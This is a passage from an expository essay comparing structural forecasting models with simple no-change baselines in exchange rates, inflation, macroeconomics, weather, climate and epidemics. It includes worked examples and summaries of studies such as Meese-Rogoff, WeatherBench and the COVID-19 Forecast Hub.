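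The remaining possible source of the forecast errors was the equations themselves. Oil shocks and policy changes may have altered the coefficients during the decade. Nobody could observe expected inflation, and the money-demand relation that all three models share had failed, particularly in the United States. Meese and Rogoff could not identify a dominant cause.

### Forty years of re-tests

Meese and Rogoff's *Was It Real?* (1985) found that the dollar models did somewhat less badly in the Reagan years. A much larger re-test, *Empirical exchange rate models of the nineties* (Cheung, Chinn and Garcia Pascual, 2005), used five models, including newer ones built on productivity, to forecast the dollar's exchange rate against five currencies one, four and twenty quarters ahead in two test periods. It made 216 comparisons between a model's mean squared error and that of the no-change forecast.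 In 151 of them the difference was not statistically significant. The no-change forecast was more accurate in 63 of the other 65. The models were more accurate in only two, fewer than chance alone would normally produce at the 10% significance level.

The models looked better when Cheung and colleagues tested only whether they could predict if the currency would rise or fall. In 50 of the 216 cases, the models predicted the direction correctly significantly more than half the time, and 22 of those cases were at the five-year horizon. The simplest theory, purchasing power parity, holds that exchange rates offset differences in inflation. It did best, accounting for 18 of the 50 cases.

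Some of this success is probably illusory, because the direction test treats forecasts as independent, but the 36 five-year forecasts in the shorter test period overlap heavily and cover fewer than three separate five-year spells. Getting the direction right also doesn't guarantee a small error. For the Canadian dollar, purchasing power parity predicted the five-year direction correctly 94% of the time in that period, yet its mean squared error was 57% larger than that of the no-change forecast.

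Engel and Wu (2024) argue in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* that the models now work. Their equation explains monthly changes in the dollar mainly by real interest rates and inflation in the US and the other country, the US trade balance and a measure of financial stress. With a measure of demand for liquid dollar assets added, it accounts for 24% to 38% of the variance in monthly changes for seven currencies between 1999 and 2023. They also repeated the 1983 test without the liquidity measure, refitting the equation on 240 months at a time. The equation significantly beat the no-change forecast only for the Canadian dollar on the first evaluation date, in 1995, but did so for all seven currencies by August 2023.

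Engel and Wu tentatively credit inflation targeting for the equation's better fit. Once traders trust a central bank to raise interest rates when inflation rises, high inflation strengthens a currency, as theory predicts. Before that, shifts in expectations unrelated to the economy could move exchange rates. The equation still explains only about a tenth of the variance for the yen and the Swiss franc.

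But the test favours the models in several ways. It uses the true values of the explanatory variables for the month being predicted, so it shows that the equation explains exchange rates, which is easier than forecasting them. The exchange rates are monthly averages, which gives the no-change forecast the stale starting point that the Reserve Bank of Australia paper criticized. The test statistic also allows for error in estimating coefficients, so a model can pass even if its actual errors are no smaller than the rule's. In *Forecasting the U.S. Dollar in the 21st Century*, Engel and a co-author found that measures of global risk forecast the dollar worse than its own level did, and they warned that even the level's apparent forecasting power might be spurious.

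The evidence for structural models is better at long horizons. *Monetary Policy and the Predictability of Nominal Exchange Rates* (Eichenbaum, Johannsen and Rebelo, 2017) studies countries whose central banks systematically raise interest rates when inflation rises. In those countries, a currency that is expensive after adjusting for price levels tends to fall over horizons longer than two years, and the link strengthens with the horizon. *Real exchange rate forecasting*, a European Central Bank paper, reports that a purchasing-power model can beat the no-change forecast if the forecaster sets the speed of adjustment in advance. Setting the speed in advance keeps the causal idea while avoiding almost all estimation error, as Dawes did by using equal weights.

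### A correct model of an unpredictable price

Engel and West (2004), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, showed that even a perfectly known model may be unable to beat no change. Suppose that an exchange rate, like a share price, depends on the fundamentals f (money, income and so on) that traders expect now and in future:

sₜ = (1 − b)(fₜ + b·Eₜfₜ₊₁ + b²·Eₜfₜ₊₂ + …)

Eₜ marks an expectation formed at time t, and the discount factor b, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose also that part of any change in fundamentals carries over to the next period, so that Δfₜ = φΔfₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where ε is news. Solving for the change in the exchange rate gives

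Δsₜ = [φ(1 − b)/(1 − bφ)]Δfₜ₋₁ + [1/(1 − bφ)]εₜ

A forecaster can know the term in Δfₜ₋₁ beforehand but not the news. As b approaches 1, the predictable term shrinks to zero and the exchange rate becomes a random walk, a series whose next change nobody can forecast. Fundamentals still cause every movement, but traders have already priced in whatever was foreseeable.

With φ = 0.5 and b = 0.5, last period's fundamentals predict 7.7% of the variance of the next change in the exchange rate. Raising b to 0.95 lowers this to 0.08%. In that case, even a forecaster who knew the true equation would beat the no-change forecast by less than 0.1% in mean squared error. No realistic amount of data could detect an advantage that small.

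If exchange rates reflect expectations of future fundamentals in this way, they should help predict fundamentals, and Engel and West found some evidence that they do. In *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals: A Generalization*, Nason and Rogers extended the argument to a wider class of macroeconomic models. In *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals: Closing a Two-Country Model*, Takashi Kano objects that in a full model of two economies, a discount factor of 1 implies joint movements of exchange rates and fundamentals that do not match the data.

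The argument explains the failure of true forecasts better than it explains the 1983 result. Meese and Rogoff's models had the later fundamentals, including the news in them, and in the simple equation above that would be enough to work out the exchange rate. The argument can explain their failure too only if traders were also reacting to information about the distant future that did not yet show up in money supplies or incomes. That is plausible but hard to check.

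Engel, Mark and West (2007) conclude in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think* that beating a random walk is too strict a test of whether a model is true. They also find that forecasts improve when researchers pool many currencies and look further ahead. Their argument supports the models as explanations, but today's exchange rate is still a better forecast of next month's rate than the models provide.

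### What a sudden shift does to a model

Inflation and growth are not market prices, so the Engel-West argument doesn't apply to them directly. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry offered a different account in books and papers from the 1990s onward. They broke forecast errors down by source and concluded that the most damaging source is a structural break in a long-run average, such as average inflation or growth. Most economic models contain such averages and forecast a gradual return to them. If the average has changed, the model keeps forecasting a return to the old one. Changes in coefficients that don't affect the averages do much less harm.

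Suppose a series fluctuates around a mean of 2 with a noise variance of 1, and the mean then jumps to 6. A model uses the exact mean of 2 but takes four periods to correct after the jump. These are the expected squared errors of the model and the no-change forecast.

| Period | Model | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The period of the jump | 1 + 16 = 17 | 2 + 16 = 18 |
| Each of the next three periods | 17 | 2 |
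| Every other period | 1 | 2 |

Neither forecast predicts the jump. In quiet times the no-change forecast has twice the model's squared error, because it carries over the noise in the last value. After the jump, the model is off by 4 for four periods, and the no-change forecast for only one. If a jump comes once every T periods, the total squared error between jumps is T + 64 for the model and 2T + 16 for the no-change forecast. The no-change forecast therefore has the lower total if jumps come more often than once every 48 periods, or 12 years of quarterly data.

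For a jump of size d, noise variance σ² and a model that needs k periods to correct, the break-even interval between jumps is (k − 1)d²/σ². If d = 4σ, a model that corrects in two periods loses to the no-change rule only when jumps come every 16 periods or more often. Real models often take much longer than four periods to correct. Many forecasters estimate a long-run average over 20 years of quarterly data, and after a jump that average moves only an eightieth of the distance each quarter.

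A rule between the two extremes, such as forecasting the average of the last four values, can beat both. The four-value average has a total error of 1.25T + 30, or 90 at 48 periods, against 112 for either the model or the no-change forecast. Forecasters can also correct the model by adding its latest error to the next forecast, which is called intercept correction. The corrected forecast recovers from a jump as fast as the no-change forecast does, but in this example it also has the same extra noise.

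### Inflation before and after the surge

Much like the exchange-rate models, the Phillips curve did not beat a simple rule. *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (2001), by the economists Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian, tested the rule that US inflation over the next four quarters would equal inflation over the past four. For 1984 to 1999, a textbook Phillips curve, many refined versions of it, and the forecasts of the Federal Reserve's staff were not clearly more accurate than the rule.

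James Stock and Mark Watson explained why in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (2007). Forecast errors had shrunk since the mid-1980s because inflation had become calmer, but simple rules had become harder to beat. Stock and Watson treated inflation as a slow-moving trend plus passing noise, and allowed the volatility of both to change over time. Before 1984 the trend moved a lot, and the best simple forecast put a weight of about 0.7 on the latest quarter. Afterwards noise dominated, and the weight fell to about a third. A four-quarter average suits the calmer period, which helps to explain Atkeson and Ohanian's result. In the 1970s and early 1980s, Phillips curves had done better than the simple rules.

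In a 2013 handbook chapter, *Forecasting Inflation*, Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright compared a wide range of methods. The most accurate forecasts were judgemental, from surveys of private forecasters and from the Federal Reserve's staff. A very simple method was nearly as accurate. Its forecasts moved from a judgemental estimate of current inflation to the long-run rate that surveyed forecasters expected, at a speed set in advance. Because the long-run rate comes from surveys, it can change as soon as forecasters notice a shift.

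The inflation surge that began in 2021 tested both kinds of forecast. Each December, Federal Reserve policymakers publish inflation projections for the next year. The table uses their estimate for the year just ending as the no-change forecast, and the estimate they published a year later as the outcome. All figures are percentages and refer to the price index for personal consumption.

| Forecast for | Policymakers' median projection | No change | Outcome |
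|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| 2022 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 2023 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 2025 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Over the five years, the policymakers' forecasts had a root mean squared error of 2.1 percentage points, and the no-change forecast had one of 2.2. With only five observations, that gap is too small to show which is more accurate. Both missed the surge in inflation. In December 2021 the policymakers expected inflation to fall back towards their 2% target, but it stayed high, so the no-change forecast was almost exactly right. A year later they again expected a fall and were nearly right, while the no-change forecast missed by 2.8 points.

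A no-change forecast does well as long as a shift lasts, and a forecast tied to a long-run average does well when the shift fades. In December 2021, forecasters could not tell from past inflation figures which would happen. Knowing the causes helped somewhat. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard (2023) attributed most of the early surge to energy prices, food prices and shortages, whose effects fade, and only a small part to the tight labour market, whose effects they expected to last longer. To use this knowledge in 2020, a forecaster would first have had to predict those shocks.

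### The record of professional forecasters

Valle e Azevedo's *Rational vs. Professional Forecasts* measures how far ahead professional forecasts of the US economy are useful. It uses forecasts from 1981 to 2009 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. The baseline is the historical average since 1968, calculated from the data available when each forecast was made. The table gives the survey's error as a share of the baseline's. Quarter 1 is the quarter in progress when the forecasters answered.

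| Quarter forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output growth, all periods | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Real output growth, recessions only | 0.72 | 1.05 | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| Rise in the price index for output, all periods | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The professionals' advantage in forecasting growth had almost disappeared by the fourth quarter. Much of their early lead probably came from answering in the middle of the quarter, when some monthly figures were already out. From the second quarter on, they did worse than the historical average during recessions. Their lasting lead on inflation is less impressive than it looks, because the average since 1968 includes the high inflation of the 1970s, which made it a weak baseline for the calmer years that followed.

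Central banks have not kept their advantage over private forecasters. Valle e Azevedo cites research showing that the Federal Reserve's staff forecast inflation and growth better than private forecasters in data up to 1991, but that this lead then faded. All forecasters still do worst at predicting recessions. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani (2018) examined growth forecasts for 63 countries and found that forecasters miss the depth of a recession by a wide margin until the year is almost over.

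Fildes and Stekler (1999), in *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, reviewed the record of US and UK forecasts and found that the evidence "unequivocally favors" using judgement to adjust model forecasts. An expert who knows about a strike, a tax change or last week's oil price can correct for it before the data reach the model. Forecasters who notice that a model has been missing in one direction can also shift its forecasts to compensate, which works as an intercept correction.

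### Central banks' structural models

Many central banks use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive the behaviour of an economy from the choices of forward-looking households and firms facing random shocks. Economists designed them partly to answer the Lucas critique, the objection that relationships estimated under one policy may change under another. The best-known version, which Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published in 2007, uses seven data series and assumes that prices and wages adjust slowly.

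Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, compared this model with simple statistical ones. For each forecast from 1992 to 2007, they refitted every model on the latest 20 years of data available at the time. Which model was most accurate depended on the variable and the horizon.

| Variable | Usually best one quarter ahead | Usually best two years ahead | No-change forecast |
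|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Autoregression | DSGE model | Poor |
| Inflation | DSGE model | Autoregression | Good from two quarters ahead |

The no-change forecast did well for interest rates up to a year ahead. On average, the DSGE model forecast output better than an autoregression and inflation worse. But the autoregression forecast output growth better in the 1990s, an advantage that disappeared by the mid-2000s. The DSGE model's inflation forecasts got worse over time relative to the simple models at most horizons.

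Earlier tests had made DSGE models look better by comparing them with a large vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts every variable from the past values of all of them. A VAR with seven variables and two lags has 105 parameters to estimate from 80 quarters of data, so forecasters usually use Bayesian methods, which pull the estimates towards preset values. Gürkaynak and colleagues found that even with these methods, the large VAR generally forecast less accurately than a three-variable VAR or a plain autoregression. Beating the large VAR was therefore weak evidence that DSGE models forecast well.

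The test period was also easy. Gürkaynak and colleagues stopped before the financial crisis because they did not expect a model with no housing or financial sector to forecast it, so their scores leave out the largest break of the period. They suspect that the model's forecasts worsened late in the sample because its designers had built it to fit data up to about 2004, so only the later forecasts were truly out of sample.

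Valle e Azevedo found a similar weakness in the Smets-Wouters model. The model implies that slow-moving prices and wages make growth predictable years ahead, but professional forecasters lose their advantage within a year. Its forecasts on real data were very weak. A version with fully flexible prices did less badly, mainly because its forecasts stayed close to the historical average. One of his explanations is that the economy's long-run averages shift for reasons outside the model, the same mechanism Clements and Hendry describe.

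Later researchers added the missing sectors. Marcin Kolasa and Michał Rubaszek (2015) compared DSGE models with and without financial frictions, meaning obstacles such as limits on borrowing. In normal times the frictions did not consistently improve forecasts. During the financial turmoil, a model with housing-market frictions beat both the standard model and one with frictions only in business lending. Including the right cause helped when that cause was affecting the economy. To benefit, a forecaster would have needed to know beforehand to include housing, and few did.

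### Built-in structure on 23 economies

Anand, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *SciML in the Wild*, tested whether adding economic relationships to neural networks improves forecasts. They used annual data for 23 countries on output, growth, inflation, government debt and external debt, and forecast one year ahead. Two of their models assumed certain relationships, such as growth returning to an average rate. One was a network trained with a penalty for breaking the relationships, and the other combined preset equations with a learned correction. They compared these with ARIMA, a recurrent network, and a neural differential equation, which learns how the variables evolve without economic assumptions.

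ARIMA was the most accurate model in 22 of the 23 countries. The neural differential equation beat both structured models in 16. Most forecasts were poor in absolute terms. Only 8 of the 115 combinations of country and model were more accurate than predicting the average of the test years, and none of those 8 involved a structured model. The penalized network improved in most countries when Anand and colleagues removed its penalty for breaking the economic relationships.

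The study provides little evidence about well-founded theory, since its relationships were rough guesses rather than equations from a DSGE model. The comparison with ARIMA is also uneven, because ARIMA was fitted on more recent data than the networks. For countries whose data begin in 1990, the main test covers only 2019 to 2024, so the pandemic and the inflation surge dominate the result. The preset equations hurt the forecasts, but so did the learned correction that one model added to them. Removing that correction improved the forecasts in 18 of the 23 countries. The network had as few as 24 annual observations to train on, so the estimation error it added probably outweighed the bias it removed.

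## Weather and epidemics: known laws, fresh measurements and human reactions

Unlike economists, weather forecasters have equations that hold every day and instruments that send them millions of new readings daily. Their structural models beat simple rules by far more than economists' models ever have. Epidemic forecasters also have sound equations, but the most important number in those equations depends on how people behave, and people change their behavior in response to an epidemic.

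### From measurements to a forecast

*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes what many consider the best global forecasts. ECMWF first estimates the current state of the atmosphere. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations measure it, but every reading has some error and they leave gaps, which ECMWF fills with its own previous forecast. Every six hours, a procedure called data assimilation adjusts the latest forecast for the present moment towards observations made within three hours of that time. The result, called an analysis, is a best estimate of the whole atmosphere, including the places nobody measured.

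A computer then solves the equations of air motion, heat and moisture on a grid with points about 9 km apart, in steps of a few minutes. Individual clouds are too small for the grid, so the model uses approximate formulas for their average effect. Scientists have to tune those formulas, and estimation error enters the model through that tuning.

Small errors in the analysis grow, so ECMWF runs the forecast 51 times, as a set called an ensemble. One run starts from the analysis itself. The other 50 start from slightly altered versions of it and use randomly varied versions of the approximate formulas. If it rains in a city in 15 of 50 runs, the raw estimate of the chance of rain there is 30%. A single 15-day run takes about 52 minutes on 64 large computing nodes.

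### How skill fades with distance

*WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) compared forecasts for 2017 and 2018 from ECMWF's physics model with those from two simple rules. It scored forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up, because that height summarizes the large-scale weather pattern. These are the typical errors, converted to metres.

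| Forecast | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence (no change) | 95 | 105 |
| Climatology (average for that week of the year) | 83 | 83 |
| ECMWF physics model | 16 | 34 |

Measured by squared error, the physics model's skill against climatology is 0.96 at three days and 0.83 at five. Persistence is a weaker baseline than climatology at both lead times, although it would beat climatology a few hours ahead. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) explains that the error of persistence levels off at √2 times that of climatology because persistence carries over the noise in today's weather.

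Far enough ahead, a single physics run also becomes worse than climatology, because it shows a realistic map of some day's weather but not the right day's. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) puts the current limit for surface temperature and wind at about ten days, even after converting single forecasts into probabilities. Ensembles beat climatology for longer because their runs spread out as predictive information declines. Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, found that ECMWF's ensemble stopped beating climatology between 16 and 23 days ahead for the weather at one place and moment, and considerably later for averages over weeks or large regions.

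Better measurements can't extend weather forecasts by much. If errors double every two days, halving the error in the starting analysis adds only two days. Small disturbances also grow faster than large ones, and the meteorologist Edward Lorenz calculated in 1969 that predictability might therefore end after a fixed time, however small the starting error. One version of his model gave 16.8 days. Rasp and colleagues reported in 2023 that useful forecasts for the middle latitudes reached about ten days out of a possible 15. They attributed half of the missing five days to the models and half to the starting analyses.

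Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit. They adjusted an AI weather model's starting state until its forecast matched what had happened. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and some skill remained at 33 days. The adjustments partly compensated for that particular model's own faults, since the same starting states cut a second AI model's error by 21% at most. The result shows that better starting states exist, but forecasters don't yet know how to find them before the outcome is known.

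### Why structure wins here

The laws of fluid motion do not change, so weather models avoid the structural breaks that make economic models fail. Most of the constants come from laboratory physics and add no estimation error. Data assimilation starts every run from the atmosphere's current state, which gives the model the main advantage of a no-change forecast. Economists do something similar with intercept correction, but they have only one quarterly figure to correct with, which statisticians may later revise.

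Weather forecasters also find out quickly when they are wrong. Since 1981, ECMWF has tracked how many days ahead it can forecast before the correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal falls below 80%. National weather centres exchange their scores under common rules, so each can see who is ahead. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) also compares each year's forecasts with those of an older, unchanged version of the model, to avoid mistaking an easy year for a better model. If both improve, the weather was probably easier to predict, and if only the current model improves, the model got better.

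By these measures, progress has been slow and steady. Over 20 years, the share of surface temperature forecasts with large errors fell from about 7% to 3%. An upgrade in November 2024 brought the largest gain in ensemble scores for the upper air since 2011. The six-day forecast for the northern hemisphere recently reached its lowest error on record, even though persistence forecasts had got worse, a decline that suggests the weather had become more changeable.

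### AI models that learn from physics

GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours from now. To forecast further ahead, it feeds its predictions back in as input. The model contains no equations of motion, and a forecast takes about a minute on one chip.

GraphCast, however, learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that ECMWF made by using data assimilation to combine decades of observations with forecasts from a 2016 version of its physics model. Wherever no instrument took a reading, ERA5 contains the physics model's estimate. Nearly all AI weather models also start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that a physics model helped to make. One exception is the experimental ECMWF system in *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026), which learns to forecast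 directly from observations.

The size of ERA5 is also why estimation error does not ruin these networks' forecasts. A small version of GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters and was trained on roughly 290 billion numbers. Neighbouring points and hours are highly correlated, so the effective amount of data is much smaller, but it is still far more than any economist has.

In 2025 ECMWF began running its own AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics model, with a single forecast from February and an ensemble from July. According to Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, AIFS typically has errors 5% to 15% lower than the physics model for forecasts several days ahead. It predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better but their strength worse, because it makes them too weak. For the upper air, AIFS can forecast about a third of a day further ahead with the same accuracy, which is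 roughly the lead ECMWF's physics model has over those of other centres. Haiden and colleagues add that the AI lead tends to shrink over time unless the models are retrained on recent data, so even the atmosphere, or the way people measure it, changes enough to affect forecast accuracy.

AI weather models have therefore beaten a structural model by training on the output of structural models. Their success doesn't favor naive baselines, but it does mean that a forecaster with a long, complete and consistent record of a system's states may not need to write down the laws that govern the system.

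### Record-breaking heat

A model trained only on past weather might fail on weather that has not happened before. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) found that GraphCast and another AI model, Pangu-Weather, predicted temperatures that were too low in several US heat waves, including the extraordinary one in the Pacific Northwest in June 2021. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested the idea worldwide. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which a point on land broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month, including 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone.

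Across all days, most of the AI models forecast temperature better than ECMWF's single high-resolution physics run. For record heat, cold and wind, the physics run was better at almost every lead time. The AI models' forecasts for record heat were too cool, by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

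Two groups replied in October 2026 that much of this pattern would appear even with perfect models. GraphCast and its rivals learned to minimize squared error, so they output the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the best possible forecast for tomorrow is 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. The temperature will pass 40°C on about 16% of such days, and will average about 41°C on those days. A forecaster who correctly gives the mean of 38°C will look 3°C too cold on the days the test selects. If the test selects only days above 42°C, the average miss rises to almost 5°C. The shortfall grows with the margin although nothing is wrong with the forecast. A single physics run is one possible outcome, not an average, so it sometimes overshoots, which improves its score when the test selects the hottest days.

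Zhang and colleagues knew about the selection problem, so they also selected cases by whether both models' forecasts broke the record, rather than by whether the outcome did. The physics run still did better, but this check can't remove the difference between an average and a single run. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) offers a fairer test, because it makes the forecasts comparable by converting each single forecast into probabilities with the same statistical method. GraphCast and FuXi, a Chinese model, then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds.

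*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoided the conversion by comparing ensembles directly. It used forecasts for 2022 from ECMWF's physics ensemble and two Google AI ensembles, GenCast and the newer WeatherNext 2. The table shows how often a heat record was hotter than every run in the ensemble, for forecasts up to five days ahead. It also gives the Brier skill score, relative to the physics ensemble, for predicting three days ahead whether a record would be broken.

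| Ensemble | Records hotter than every run | Skill on records |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics ensemble | 39–45% | 0 |
| The same, with a statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.14 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 0.21 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.24 |

The second row shows the physics ensemble after a regression adjusts it for its past errors at each place. This adjustment takes little compute and fixed most of the missed records, but the adjusted ensemble then predicted records too often.

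The ranking of the AI and physics ensembles depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's latest analyses, on which the AI ensembles had trained. When they used the ERA5 reanalysis instead, the AI lead mostly disappeared, and the physics ensemble did better at some lead times. The two datasets differ considerably: ERA5 contained about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and the newer analyses about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. The AI ensembles did better again when checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations, which none of the models had trained on directly. They still missed about half of the station records entirely, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

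Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on the same year, using thresholds progressively further past the old record. All four beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records, by 18% to 41% two days ahead and by 2% to 17% ten days ahead. Results for wind were less clear, and a small version of GenCast did worse than the physics ensemble throughout. For heat, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain two days ahead came from days on which no record fell, because it raised fewer false alarms. On days when a record fell, it was hardly better than the physics ensemble. The most extreme threshold had only 28 cases of heat, too few for a firm conclusion.

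The AI ensembles performed better on record heat than Zhang and colleagues expected, at least in the one year that both October studies examined. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that this may not be full extrapolation, because a temperature that is new to one town may have occurred in another region, and the models are trained on data from the whole globe. Strong cyclones remain a weakness. ECMWF has kept both its physics model and its AI model, and upgraded both in May 2026.

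### Decades ahead: past climate projections

The planet's average temperature can be projected decades ahead, unlike the weather on a particular day, because it responds slowly and roughly linearly to the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations. That number rose to 14 after allowing for differences between the greenhouse gas and other influences that the modellers had assumed and those that occurred.

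Their skill scores used a forecast of no warming as the baseline, which is easy to beat on a rising series. This was still a fair standard for the earliest projections, because global temperature had hardly risen between the 1940s and 1970, and extending the recent trend would also have missed the warming. Early modellers used physics to predict the change before it appeared in the data. A forecaster starting in 2007 had three decades of warming to extrapolate, so a trend line would have been a much harder baseline to beat.

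The best-known miss, James Hansen's central projection of 1988, overstated the warming mainly because of wrong assumptions about human emissions. It assumed faster growth in methane and in the refrigerant gases that governments were about to restrict. The model's physical response to a given amount of trapped heat was about right.

### The equations of an epidemic

The standard model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into those who can still catch the disease (S), those who are infectious (I) and those who have recovered (R):

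dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the share of infectious people who recover each day. Dividing the rate of new infections by the rate of recovery gives the effective reproduction number, Rₑ = βS/(γN), the average number of people each case infects. Infections grow at a rate of γ(Rₑ − 1) per day, so they rise when Rₑ is above 1 and fall when it is below.

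The biology in these equations is sound, and doctors can measure γ. But β combines how easily the germ spreads with how many contacts people have, and contacts can change within days. Suppose people are infectious for five days (γ = 0.2), Rₑ is 1.2 and there are 100 new cases this week. A model with these exact values forecasts growth of 4% a day. The table compares that forecast with what happens if people cut their contacts by a quarter right after it is made, which lowers Rₑ to 0.9.

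| Weeks ahead | Model's forecast | Outcome if contacts fall by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 87 |
| 2 | 175 | 76 |
| 4 | 306 | 57 |

The model is exactly right if contacts stay the same. If contacts fall, a no-change forecast of 100 is more accurate at every horizon, and at four weeks the model's error is almost six times as large. Weather models don't have this problem, because a storm warning doesn't change how the air behaves.

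### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub recorded how such models performed in real time. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched it in April 2020, as *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* describes. Dozens of teams submitted weekly forecasts in a common format. Some used transmission equations, others used statistical rules or neural networks, and many combined these approaches. The organizers also produced a baseline that repeated the last observed weekly number as its forecast, with a margin of uncertainty based on the size of past week-to-week changes.

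Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 27 models that had forecast deaths regularly between April 2020 and October 2021. Two-thirds of them were more accurate than the no-change baseline. The most consistently accurate forecast was the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts each week. Error grew with how far ahead the models forecast, and at 20 weeks it was three to five times as large as at one week.

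Models generally looked worse under a different scoring method. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) scored 22 models of deaths in 2021 with a method that researchers normally use to test expert judgement. The method gives heavy weight to whether outcomes fall inside the stated ranges as often as they should. Most of the models did worse than a naive baseline, and many gave narrow ranges that missed the outcomes. The Hub's ensemble scored well in both evaluations.

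COVID-19 deaths are easier to forecast than cases because people who die usually caught the disease weeks earlier, so the cases already on record contain much of the information about deaths two or three weeks ahead. Case forecasters have no such early signal. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead from 24 teams. Most teams beat the no-change baseline over the whole period, and ensembles again did best. But the forecasts were worst when cases were changing quickly, much as economic forecasts fail in recessions. As the winter wave of 2020 and the Delta and Omicron waves grew, the ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half.

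*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* collected forecasts up to four weeks ahead during the autumn wave of 2020, when both governments were tightening restrictions. Its main evaluation covers only forecasts up to two weeks ahead, because the researchers considered the longer ones of limited use.

### Influenza seasons

Influenza should be easier to forecast, since it returns every winter and people rarely change their habits much because of it. Sarabeth Mathis and colleagues (2024) evaluated forecasts of hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead, which teams had sent to FluSight, the CDC's annual challenge. Only 6 of 23 models beat the no-change baseline in the 2021–22 season, but 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The challenge's ensemble ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23.

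The first of those seasons was hard to forecast. Influenza had almost vanished the winter before, while people were avoiding COVID-19, and then came back with an unusual second wave in spring. Hospitals had only recently begun reporting admissions nationally, so teams had little past data to learn from.

Flusion, the winning model of the 2023–24 season, dealt with the short history by pooling data, as the winners of the M5 sales competition had done. Evan Ray and colleagues built it from gradient-boosted trees and an autoregression, with no transmission equations. They trained the trees on many locations at once and included two other measures of influenza with much longer records than hospital admissions. When they later analyzed the model's components, they traced most of its success to this pooled training.

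### When people react

People change their behaviour even without government orders, so a modeller can't capture the changes just by adjusting β on the dates of the orders. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2020) used mobile phone records to study this in the first US wave. Visits to shops and other businesses fell by 60%, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of the fall. People mostly stayed at home by choice, and did so more where more people were dying.

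People's reactions to an epidemic create a feedback that the basic equations leave out. When deaths rise, frightened people reduce their contacts, and the wave peaks long before equations with a fixed β predict. When deaths fall, people relax and the next wave begins. A published forecast can add to this effect. In September 2014 the CDC estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by the following January if nothing changed. Aid arrived, families changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and the whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases. The CDC had stated its condition clearly, so the gap does not show that the equations were wrong, but it does show how little we can learn about what will happen from an estimate that assumes fixed behaviour.

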